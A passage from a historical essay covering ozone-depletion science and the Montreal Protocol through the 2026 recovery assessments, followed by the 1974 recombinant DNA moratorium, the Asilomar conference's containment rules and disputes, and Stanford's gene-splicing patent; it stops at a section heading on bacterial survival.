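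The next big revision raised the estimated ozone loss. In 1977 Carleton Howard and Kenneth Evenson measured the third reaction directly and found it more than ten times faster than modellers had assumed. The faster reaction produced more hydroxyl, which released more chlorine from hydrogen chloride. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports that the new estimate of 16.5% was more than double the old one, and that the Academy's panel calculated that half of the loss would occur within 30 years. According to a British government report, however, scientists understood ozone depletion too poorly for such estimates to mean much.

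The British caution looked more justified as the estimate of ozone loss fell again. Around 1980 chemists found that hydroxyl reacts faster than they had believed with nitric acid and a related compound. These reactions use up hydroxyl, leaving more chlorine in compounds that do not destroy ozone, so the estimate dropped to between 5 and 9%. Later revisions, including a slower measured rate for the reaction between chlorine monoxide and oxygen atoms, helped to bring it down to between 2 and 4%.

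In 1976 the Academy's panel gave a range of 2 to 20% for the predicted ozone loss, and every later estimate fell inside it. The revisions changed the size of the predicted loss without casting doubt on the chlorine cycle, though a newspaper reader could reasonably have concluded that the scientists were guessing. The 1982 panel, which lowered the overall estimate, also concluded that ozone had already declined at altitudes of 35 to 40 km, where the theory predicted that the cycle would be most effective.

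Some modellers also worried about growing emissions. In November 1984 Michael Prather, Michael McElroy and Steven Wofsy calculated that total ozone might fall by more than 15% once chlorine became as plentiful as reactive nitrogen in the lower stratosphere. They thought this could happen by the middle of the twenty-first century if emissions grew by 3% a year. Harold Schiff, who had chaired the Academy's 1979 panel, discussed the subject in the same issue of *Nature* under the heading "Ozone fears revisited" (Schiff (1984), in *Atmospheric chemistry*).

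### Industry opposition and Rowland's standing

The opposition had begun well before the estimates fell. In 1975 the aerosol industry sponsored an American tour by Richard Scorer, a British professor who forcefully dismissed the theory. The president of one aerosol company suggested that the Soviet KGB had orchestrated the criticism of CFCs. Other opponents argued that volcanoes put far more chlorine into the air than spray cans did, but rain removes most volcanic hydrogen chloride before it can reach the stratosphere. Rowland noted that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, one of the largest of the century, added no significant amount of hydrogen chloride there.

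In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limiting total CFC production, and producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the plan. Their case was stronger than before because the predicted ozone loss was shrinking, and they could also point out that nobody had detected a fall in total ozone. The EPA did not pursue the proposal. DuPont largely stopped its research into substitutes around the same time, since customers had little reason to pay more for them while CFCs remained legal.

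Rowland was only partly isolated during these years. Chemistry departments stopped inviting him to speak, but atmospheric scientists kept working with him. The National Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 1978, and he later chaired the group that reviewed total ozone trends for an international panel. The hostility therefore came mostly from industry and from chemists outside atmospheric science, and it did not keep his evidence out of the formal assessments.

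### The losses at Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s. Its instrument compared two wavelengths of ultraviolet light, one that ozone absorbs and one that it hardly affects. Scientists express the result in Dobson units. One hundred units equal a layer of pure ozone 1 mm thick at ground-level pressure, and the world average is about 300 units.

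In the 1960s the average October ozone level at Halley Bay was between 300 and 320 Dobson units. It started to fall in the late 1970s and was below 200 in 1984. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported the decline in May 1985 and suggested that rising CFC levels were responsible. By then more than a third of the ozone above the station was disappearing each spring. A year earlier, the Academy had estimated an eventual worldwide loss of 2 to 4%.

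One station could have had a faulty instrument, but NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite soon confirmed that the loss covered the whole south polar region. NASA's software had flagged the low readings as suspect, and NASA scientists were still checking them when Farman's paper appeared. The popular story that NASA's computers had thrown the readings away is false. Scientists now define the ozone hole as the area where ozone is below 220 units (Kovac, 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*).

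In the 1950s Gordon Dobson, the British physicist who designed the instrument, expected Antarctic ozone to peak in early spring, as it does in the Arctic. He was surprised when it stayed level, at around 300 Dobson units, until November. He had discovered the polar vortex, a ring of winds that shuts out ozone-rich air until it breaks down in mid-spring. Some later critics cited his work to argue that the hole was natural and older than the CFC problem. But the vortex explained only why ozone rose late, not why it began to fall sharply in spring two decades later.

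### Why the modellers had not predicted it

The chlorine cycle proposed in 1974 could not explain the hole because it needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower polar stratosphere, where most of the ozone was disappearing. Later models had also mostly left out reactions on particles, a gap Molina and Rowland had acknowledged in 1974.

Polar air contains plenty of particles in winter. The vortex traps the air in darkness for months, and temperatures fall to around −80°C, cold enough for clouds of nitric acid and water to form. On the surfaces of these clouds, the two compounds that normally store chlorine react with each other or with water:

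- HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃
- H₂O + ClONO₂ → HOCl + HNO₃

The chlorine products escape into the air, and the nitric acid stays in the cloud. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the products and releases chlorine atoms. With most of the nitrogen compounds locked in cloud particles, there is little nitrogen dioxide left to turn chlorine monoxide back into chlorine nitrate. Chlorine monoxide builds up until its molecules begin to react with each other:

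- 2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)
- ClO + ClO + M → Cl₂O₂ + M
- Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → Cl + ClOO
- ClOO + M → Cl + O₂ + M
- Overall: 2 O₃ → 3 O₂

This cycle returns both chlorine atoms and needs no free oxygen atoms. Bromine from halons, gases used to extinguish fires, speeds up the destruction. Chlorine nitrate, which had lowered the Academy's estimate in 1976, turned out to be a source of the chlorine that destroys polar ozone.

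Scientists had parts of the explanation before Farman's paper. A satellite team had described the polar clouds in 1982. At a 1984 conference in West Germany, Haruo Sato and Rowland presented work on the reaction of chlorine nitrate with water and its possible importance in the atmosphere. In 1986 Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), proposed with Rowland and two other colleagues that reactions on the clouds explained the hole. Laboratory groups, including Molina's, measured the key reactions in 1987.

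The Academy's range of 2 to 20% accounted for errors in the reactions its panel knew about. It did not account for the possibility that a whole class of reactions was missing, and the panel had no way to express that risk as a percentage. Molina and Rowland's plain statement of ignorance about particles was a better guide to where a surprise might come from, although it did not indicate whether the surprise would be good or bad.

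### How scientists established the cause

By 1986 scientists had established beyond reasonable doubt that ozone was being lost over Antarctica, but they disagreed about the cause. Some thought that changing winds were bringing in air with less ozone. Others suspected natural nitrogen compounds, perhaps produced during a period of strong solar activity. A third group blamed chlorine from CFCs. Researchers also briefly considered the unusually cold springs as a cause, until they found that the cooling came after the ozone loss, because a stratosphere with less ozone absorbs less sunlight and warms more slowly after winter.

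If nitrogen compounds were destroying the ozone, there should have been a lot of them inside the vortex, and if rising air was responsible, it should have carried up gases from below. Solomon led ground expeditions to McMurdo Station, Antarctica, in 1986 and 1987. Instruments there measured high concentrations of chlorine monoxide at the altitudes where ozone was vanishing, and very little nitrogen dioxide. Measurements from aircraft later suggested that air in the vortex had been sinking, not rising.

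The clearest evidence came from NASA's ER-2, a high-altitude research aircraft that flew into the vortex from Punta Arenas, Chile. On 23 August 1987 Anderson's instruments recorded chlorine monoxide in parts per billion, a very high concentration for that altitude. Ozone was still almost the same inside the vortex as outside, because the sun had returned only a few days earlier and the chlorine had not had time to destroy much of it. On 16 September chlorine monoxide was again very high, and about two-thirds of the ozone in the vortex had gone. The edge of the vortex was ragged that day, and as the aircraft crossed it, ozone fell wherever chlorine monoxide rose, even at small scales.

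The August flight showed that the chlorine was there before the ozone disappeared. This made it much less likely that the matching pattern on a single day had another explanation, such as air from two different sources. The flights and the laboratory rates together were enough to attribute the Antarctic loss to chlorine from CFCs.

Losses over populated regions were harder to detect. In 1985, statistical reviews of northern ground stations found no significant change in total ozone. Rowland and Neil Harris then re-examined the record from Arosa, Switzerland, which began in 1931. They analysed each calendar month separately rather than as part of one series, because ozone varies much more from year to year in late winter than in summer. They found significantly less ozone in several autumn and winter months after 1970. They also found winter losses at two American stations by comparing two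 consecutive 11-year periods, which limited the effect of the 11-year solar cycle.

In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group convened by NASA and other agencies, confirmed the pattern at all 18 northern stations with long enough records. By 1995 losses in the northern temperate zone approached 10% in winter and spring and 5% in summer and autumn. The similarity to Rowland's old forecast of 7 to 13% is partly luck. His forecast was for a distant steady state and included only reactions between gases, while the observed losses came earlier, and reactions on particles, including those from Pinatubo, contributed to them.

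Evidence that ozone loss increased ultraviolet light was good in Antarctica and poor elsewhere. At the South Pole, UV-B rose 150% when ozone fell 50%. At Palmer Station, on the Antarctic Peninsula, the peak UV reading on one day in October 1993 was 25% higher than San Diego's highest of the year. But Rowland pointed out that no one had kept well-calibrated ultraviolet records long enough to compare trends over several decades. The prediction of extra skin cancers was therefore still based on the known effects of ultraviolet light, and no one had counted additional cases caused by thinner ozone.

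### Did governments act on theory or on a disaster?

The order of events helps to show how much proof governments wanted before they acted.

| Date | State of the evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Estimated eventual loss of 7.5%; no one had detected a loss | The United States bans most CFC spray cans |
| March 1985 | Estimated eventual loss of 2 to 4%; Farman's paper not yet published | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, which sets no limits on CFCs |
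| September 1987 | Antarctic hole confirmed, cause still disputed | Montreal Protocol requires a 50% cut in CFC production by the end of the century |
| March 1988 | Antarctic cause established; northern losses confirmed | DuPont says it will stop making CFCs |
| 1990 | Assessments confirm both findings | Governments agree in London to end CFC production by 2000 |
| 1992 | Losses still growing | Governments agree in Copenhagen to bring the deadline forward to 1996 for industrial countries |

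Roger Pielke and Michele Betsill argued in *Policy for Science for Policy* (1997) that governments acted while the science was still uncertain, contrary to the common belief that they waited for scientists to settle the matter. The spray-can ban is good evidence for this. The Academy's 1976 report said some regulation would almost certainly be necessary but recommended waiting up to two years, and newspapers disagreed about whether it had supported a ban. US agencies went ahead with a ban anyway. Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted CFC sprays.

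The opposite reading is that governments took serious action only after a visible disaster. Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up. Production for other uses kept growing, and the amount of CFC-11 in northern air rose by almost half between 1979 and 1987. The Vienna Convention committed governments to research and cooperation but did not require any cuts. Binding international limits came only after Farman's paper.

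Neither reading fits all the dates. Delegates in Montreal adopted the protocol on 16 September 1987, the same day as the decisive ER-2 flight, so they could not have known its result. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that the talks had not relied on the Antarctic hole, because its cause was unknown. The EPA's case for deep cuts rested mainly on model predictions for continued growth in CFC use. But every delegate had heard of the hole, and satellite maps of it had been in the news for more than a year. The hole very probably had some influence on their governments.

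Governments seem to have done more as the evidence grew. On the basis of theory, they banned the uses of CFCs that were cheap to replace. They agreed to halve production after scientists measured a large ozone loss they could not yet explain, and to end it after scientists had established the cause. The first Montreal targets would not have solved the problem. Scientists calculated at the time that emissions had to fall by about 85% just to stop CFC levels from rising. But the protocol required governments to review the controls regularly, so they could tighten them without negotiating a new treaty.

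DuPont's position changed in a similar way. In 1986 the company accepted that there should be international limits on CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Less than three weeks later, and nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings, DuPont said it would stop producing CFCs. This roughly honoured its 1975 promise to act on reputable evidence of harm. Commercial interests may also have made the decision easier, because CFCs were a small part of DuPont's sales and a worldwide phase-out would create a market for substitutes that the company was well placed to make.

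Manufacturers drew on the chemistry of 1974 to develop those substitutes. CFCs survive near the ground because they contain no hydrogen for hydroxyl to attack, so the substitutes were similar compounds that did contain hydrogen. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still carry some chlorine, but much of it never reaches the stratosphere. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, have no chlorine. Many HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, though, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them.

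### Recovery

Levels of the gases responded quickly to the controls. Methyl chloroform, a solvent that lasts only about five years in the air, peaked in 1992, and CFC-11 had levelled off by 1995. The parties to the treaty have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The stratosphere has improved much more slowly because CFCs last so long. Levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

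The size of the hole in any one year is a poor measure of recovery. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992. At its worst it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average maximum of 50.1 million tons from 1990 to 2010, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season (NOAA, 2026). Chlorine levels had hardly changed in between, but an unusually large and strong polar vortex had created a bigger area of very cold air in 2026.

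In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (*Nature*, 2025), Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues used a method from climate science to separate recovery from weather. They used models to work out at which heights and in which months ozone should increase as chlorine declines, then looked for that pattern in satellite data from 2005 onwards. The data matched the pattern, and natural variation was very unlikely to have produced it. They reported 95% confidence that the recovery was mainly due to the reduction in ozone-depleting substances. This is stronger evidence than a run of small ozone holes, because a few mild winters would not normally produce the same pattern by month and height.

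Scientists working for WMO and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. In 2022 they expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) says that the executive summary of the next assessment is out and the full report is due at the end of 2026. The new assessment also covers proposals to cool the planet by injecting particles into the stratosphere, where the particles could provide new surfaces for chlorine reactions. In November NOAA and NASA scientists said that the ozone layer was still on track to recover later this century.

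Some emissions continue because the treaty exempts substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals. Governments had assumed that only about 0.5% of this production would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, concluded that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

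Modellers have also estimated what would have happened without the treaty. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year. In that world, average global ozone was 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. Late in the simulation, the lower stratosphere over the tropics became cold enough for reactions like those in the Antarctic clouds, and ozone there collapsed. The 2065 figure probably overstates what the treaty prevented, because governments were unlikely to have let production grow for decades while ozone disappeared over their cities.

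Comparisons over shorter periods depend less on such assumptions. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated in 2015 that the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013 without the protocol. Newman estimated that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if levels of ozone-depleting substances had still been at their 2000 peak.

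## Recombinant DNA: a halt requested without data on harm

The biologists who called for a halt in July 1974 had less evidence than the chemists who had warned about CFCs a month earlier. Laboratory measurements supported most of the chemists' theory. But nobody had measured the steps by which a gene-splicing experiment might make someone ill, and nobody knew of a case in which one had.

### How gene splicing works

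DNA consists of two strands built from four chemical units called bases: A, T, G and C. An A on one strand pairs with a T on the other, and a G with a C. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein.

Bacteria make restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sequences. One of them, EcoRI, cuts at GAATTC. In a random sequence those six letters would turn up about once every 4⁶, or 4,096, bases. The enzyme cuts the two strands at different points, which leaves a short single strand, AATT, on each end. Any two ends cut by EcoRI can therefore stick together, even if one comes from a frog and the other from a bacterium. By the summer of 1973 researchers could splice a gene in four steps:

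1. They cut the foreign DNA and a plasmid with the same enzyme. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its main chromosome.
2. They mix the pieces, and a second enzyme, DNA ligase, seals the joints.
3. They treat bacteria with a calcium solution so that some of them take up the new ring.
4. They grow the bacteria on an antibiotic. If the plasmid carries a gene for resistance, only the bacteria that took it up survive, and each one grows into a colony of identical cells, or clone.

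Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist who helped develop the method, explained in *The Manipulation of Genes* what made it new in evolutionary terms. Natural barriers normally stop unrelated organisms from exchanging genes, he wrote, and biologists still understood those barriers poorly.

### Berg's halted experiment

Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Its effect on people was uncertain. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, it could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, but information available by 1973 on several million people who had received it in early polio vaccine did not suggest any change in their cancer rates.

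Berg wanted to know whether the virus SV40 could carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His colleague David Jackson set out to join the virus's DNA to a bacterial plasmid. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, planned to put the joined molecule into the bacterium *E. coli*, which would copy the virus genes for her to study. She described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg on 28 June. Pollack feared that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and he urged Berg not to use "a bug that grows in your gut".

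Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted other scientists, including virologists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg. In October 1971 Jackson made the molecule, which was the first to combine DNA from two unrelated species. By the winter Berg had decided against putting it into bacteria, and nobody in the laboratory put it into a living cell. Mertz made it again in June 1972 by a much easier method, after she and Ronald Davis discovered the sticky ends that EcoRI leaves. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried it in *E. coli*, she said she had sterilised it instead.

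Berg probably did plan to put these molecules into bacteria, although the National Library of Medicine says he never planned to. The historian Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, draws on a 1977 interview with Mertz and on Berg's papers to show that this was the purpose of Mertz's thesis project. Fredrickson also describes it as part of the plan.

In January 1973 Berg organised a meeting on laboratory biohazards, which turned up no evidence that any of the viruses under study caused human cancer. Afterwards he had his staff's blood tested, and everyone had antibodies to SV40, though none was ill. The antibodies suggested that the virus was infecting people in the laboratory, although some staff might have acquired them from polio vaccine.

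### The Singer and Söll letter

Berg's decision left the field open to researchers who did not need tumour viruses. In March 1973 Cohen and Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics and found that *E. coli* copied the hybrid. Boyer described the result in June at the Gordon Conference, although Cohen had wanted to keep it quiet until they published. (Time's *DOOMSDAY* names Cohen as the speaker, but Yi and Fredrickson say it was Boyer.) Someone in the audience called out that they could now combine any DNA.

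Edward Ziff and another researcher from Cambridge, England, asked the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The discussion lasted about half an hour on the last morning. The participants who were still there voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and to publish the letter.

In an early draft, Singer and Söll (1973) wrote that some of the hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public. Berg objected that this made the work sound as though it might very well be dangerous, when nobody had any way of knowing. In the version that *Science* published on 21 September, they wrote that certain molecules "may prove hazardous". According to The Spectator (1973), Ziff stressed that the risks were hypothetical and that the body has defences against foreign DNA, but added that all this was untested.

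### What the Berg letter asked scientists to stop

The Academy put Berg in charge of a study committee, and he and six other scientists met at MIT on 17 April 1974. By then John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*. The bacteria copied this DNA and transcribed it into RNA, the first step towards making a protein. Yi thinks this experiment prompted the moratorium, because it suggested that bacteria could carry and use genes from any source, including harmful ones. Berg later recalled the geneticist Norton Zinder saying that if those present had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do such experiments.

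Four more scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, signed before publication. The letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues divided the worrying experiments as follows.

| Experiment | What the signatories feared | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Building new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not already have | Harmless bacteria might start to make toxins, or infections might stop responding to drugs | Stop |
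| Joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA | Bacteria living in people might spread the virus genes and cause cancer or other diseases | Stop |
| Joining animal DNA to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria | Animal DNA often contains sequences found in tumour viruses, so a researcher might transfer one by accident | Weigh carefully; do not undertake "lightly" |

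All three fears arose from the use of *E. coli*. Strains of it live in the human intestine and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A gene added to a laboratory strain might therefore spread to a more dangerous species.

The signatories set no end date. They asked scientists to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

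### A claim of ignorance

Berg and colleagues wrote of "potential rather than demonstrated risk", meaning that nobody knew whether the experiments were dangerous. They did not claim that the experiments were dangerous, or even probably dangerous.

The fear had some basis. The signatories knew that *E. coli* lives in people, that plasmids move between bacteria, and that SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. But for an experiment with tumour-virus DNA to give someone cancer, four things would have to happen: bacteria carrying the DNA would have to survive in a person or pass it to other bacteria that could, the bacteria would have to keep the DNA, the virus genes would have to reach human cells in working order, and those cells would have to become cancerous. Suppose these steps are independent. If each has an even chance, the chance of all four is about 6%. If each has a chance of one in a thousand,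 the chance of all four is one in a trillion. These numbers are invented, but nobody in 1974 had the data to say which was closer to the truth.

A temporary halt was still a reasonable request. Bacteria multiply, so a single escape might be impossible to reverse, whereas waiting would delay a few kinds of experiment that had only just become possible. The signatories' own research was among the work delayed.

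The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who attended Asilomar, later described the problem with waiting by asking how anyone could find out the real hazard without experimenting and taking some minimum of risk. Some of the halted experiments were the ones most likely to give the answer. But the halt Berg and colleagues requested could end once scientists had good enough safeguards, even if the hazard was still unknown.

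A request to stop can also alarm people more than its wording justifies. Readers could fairly assume that eleven prominent scientists would interrupt work in their own field only if they strongly suspected danger. Paul Marks, who chaired the Academy's medical division, had anticipated this in 1973, when he wrote that he was as concerned about "unreasonably gloomy predictions" as about the hazards themselves.

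Some bacteriologists resented the letter. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection in Britain, wished it had been written "less pompously". He was annoyed partly because *Nature*'s version dropped a word and so seemed to ban research he had done for years. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama instead stopped his own plasmid experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions in some areas. Every laboratory seems to have observed the moratorium.

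### How Asilomar turned ignorance into rules

The international meeting opened at Asilomar on 24 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The journalists had agreed not to file stories until the meeting ended.

The participants had little new evidence about the hazards. Anderson and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it later wrote its guidelines, thought the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb such findings properly.

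A new safeguard, biological containment, did the most to break the deadlock. It means using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, whereas most earlier discussion had concerned physical barriers such as sealed cabinets. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on it on the second afternoon. A group of researchers stayed up that night and had designed a safer carrier virus by morning.

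The organisers spent the last night drafting a statement based on the principles that every experiment should include containment in its design and that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), set out four levels of containment and listed experiments to defer.

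| Level | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets |
| Moderate | Joining DNA from tumour viruses or warm-blooded animals to plasmids | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
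| High | Making a highly virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Deferred | Cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens; cloning toxin genes; growing more than 10 litres of bacteria able to make harmful products | None thought adequate |

Seven months earlier, Berg and colleagues had asked everyone to stop work with tumour-virus DNA. That work could now go ahead with weakened bacteria in a moderate-risk laboratory. The participants relaxed the restriction mainly because they expected containment to improve, although no one had shown that the work was safe.

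Under the standard the NIH adopted in 1976, only about one bacterium in 100 million from one class of weakened strain should survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria, so a spill of that size would leave about 10 survivors. Ten litres would leave about 100,000, which is one reason to treat large cultures more strictly.

### Estimating risk without data

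Berg and colleagues admitted in the statement that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first". The scientists at Asilomar ranked experiments by a few features they thought were associated with danger. They rated an experiment as less risky if the same combination of genes already occurred in nature, and as riskier if the DNA came from an organism that caused disease. They considered purified genes with known functions safer than random fragments. They treated DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, as riskier than DNA from frogs or insects, because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

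This produced a ranking of risks but no probabilities, and parts of the ranking depended on unproven theories. The worry about hidden viruses, for example, drew support from a 1969 hypothesis by Robert Huebner and George Todaro that all vertebrates inherit tumour-virus genes and that these genes can cause cancer if activated.

The ranking also depended on who did it. The working group on plasmids recommended detailed restrictions on many classes of experiment. The group on animal viruses first wrote two pages proposing to allow most work under existing rules for tumour viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis of the NIH, dissented and wanted researchers to wait for safer plasmids and carrier viruses. The group moved towards his position the next day, and the final statement required weakened bacteria for most of this work. Stanley Falkow, a member of the plasmid group, later complained that the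 strictest prohibitions had fallen on people who worked with microorganisms.

"Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules" acknowledged that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and even less about whether added genes would help or hinder them. It called its risk rankings "interim assignments", to be raised or lowered with experience, so later experiments could change the rules without another moratorium. It also asked for research on survival and infection before anyone used the technique on a large scale.

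### Watson, Cohen and Lederberg object

The final vote took place just before lunch on 27 February. Brenner had tested opinion that morning by proposing that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that "the pause is over", and nearly everyone agreed. When Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement, only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, Cohen and Lederberg.

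Watson's opposition was the most surprising because he had signed the Berg letter. On the second day he called for an end to the moratorium without the kind of categorical restrictions the plasmid group wanted. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months, which was a fair question because the evidence on harm had hardly changed.

Lederberg worried about the recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". Scientists could easily revise a provisional guideline, but changing a law might take years even if the hazard turned out to be trivial. He also cared about the risk, and was one of the people Berg consulted before Berg halted his own experiment in 1971.

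Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its final wording. The organisers had promised to redraft it after the meeting to reflect the discussion, the votes and any comments participants sent in later. His colleagues probably knew that the text they were approving would change, but this still makes their near-unanimous vote weaker evidence that they agreed on the details.

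None of the three objections relied on evidence that the experiments were safe. The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### Weapons, self-interest and the fear of legislation

In his opening remarks, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, excluded the genetic engineering of people and the military use of gene splicing from the meeting. He thought the ethics and politics of altering people would obscure the technical discussion. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and about who should control research, but did not invite him.

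Excluding weapons and human genetic engineering probably helped 150 people agree on laboratory rules in three and a half days. The exclusion is easier to defend for human genetic engineering, which was not yet possible, than for weapons. Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that the researchers were terrified that they might create diseases by accident. Someone could also create a disease on purpose, and weakened bacteria and air locks would not prevent that.

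Critics also objected that scientists were judging their own work. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, sent the conference an open letter saying that their profession was not capable of "wisely regulating this development alone" and asking it to continue the moratorium until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The group's *Dealing With Experts* argued that estimates of risk and benefit were largely speculative and that a scientist's stake in a technology could influence them. The organisers had deliberately invited people who were doing or considering such research, which gave this concern some support.

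These scientists had restricted themselves before anyone forced them to, which self-interest would not predict. Singer defended self-regulation but also accepted oversight by non-scientists, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Science Administrator as Advocate*. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) credited the conference with opening a new era of public discussion about science policy, although they were judging their own meeting.

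A lack of relevant expertise may have been a bigger problem than self-interest. Anderson asked members of the plasmid group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. Kourilsky regretted the absence of ecologists with a global point of view. The organisers conceded part of this in their statement, writing that molecular biologists generally did not study how bacteria survive and spread, and would need help from people who did.

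There is good evidence that some participants wanted to avoid legislation. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told them about negligence, strict liability and the possibility that the secretary of labor would have the final say over their laboratories. According to Fredrickson, this made them more determined to reach an agreement the next morning. But fear of legislation cannot explain why Pollack telephoned Berg in 1971 or why the Gordon Conference voted to publish its letter, since both actions drew attention to a problem that outsiders had not noticed. That fear could have affected how quickly the scientists agreed and who they thought should enforce the rules. Congress passed none of the bills on the subject, and the NIH guidelines did not bind companies that worked without federal money.

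### Stanford's patent

Yi also describes a commercial interest that most people at Asilomar did not know about. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported on the frog experiment and on the prospect of bacteria that could make insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent. Cohen submitted the invention disclosure on 24 June, a month before *Science* published the letter in which he and others called for the moratorium. Stanford filed the application in November, while the moratorium was in force.

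The university asked others who had co-written the key papers to sign away any claim to be inventors. Morrow and Robert Helling refused. Morrow wrote to Berg about it in January 1975 and asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent work that the NIH had largely paid for. On 10 February, two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers reported to a Stanford administrator on how it might look to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". Berg knew about the application and feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Helling asked Cohen about the application at the conference, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

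Cohen said in his defence that the patent had been Stanford's idea and that he would gain nothing from it personally. Stanford also argued that it could use licences to make companies follow safety rules. But Reimers had conceded in August 1974 that the main safeguard was responsible conduct by scientists, not patent rights.

The patent does not show that anyone exaggerated the hazard, since a moratorium and strict rules would have made the technique harder to sell. It could have given Cohen and Boyer a reason to play down the hazard, and Cohen did vote against the statement, though he gave a different reason. The secrecy is harder to defend than the patent, because it kept the other participants from taking their interest in the patent into account. When scientists criticised Cohen at a symposium in June 1976, he said that Stanford would require industrial licensees to follow the NIH guidelines.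 Soon afterwards he told Reimers that he would not object if the university dropped the application, but Stanford went ahead.

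## Recombinant DNA: what experiments and experience showed

A gene-splicing experiment could give someone cancer only if every step in a chain occurred, from the bacteria surviving to human cells changing. The whole chain could be no more likely than its least likely step, so good evidence that any one step almost never happened would be enough to show that the risk was very low.

Waiting to see whether laboratory workers fell ill was a weaker test, because cancer can take decades to appear. And if everyone stayed healthy under strict rules, it could be because the rules protected them or because the bacteria were harmless.

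### How long the weakened bacteria survived

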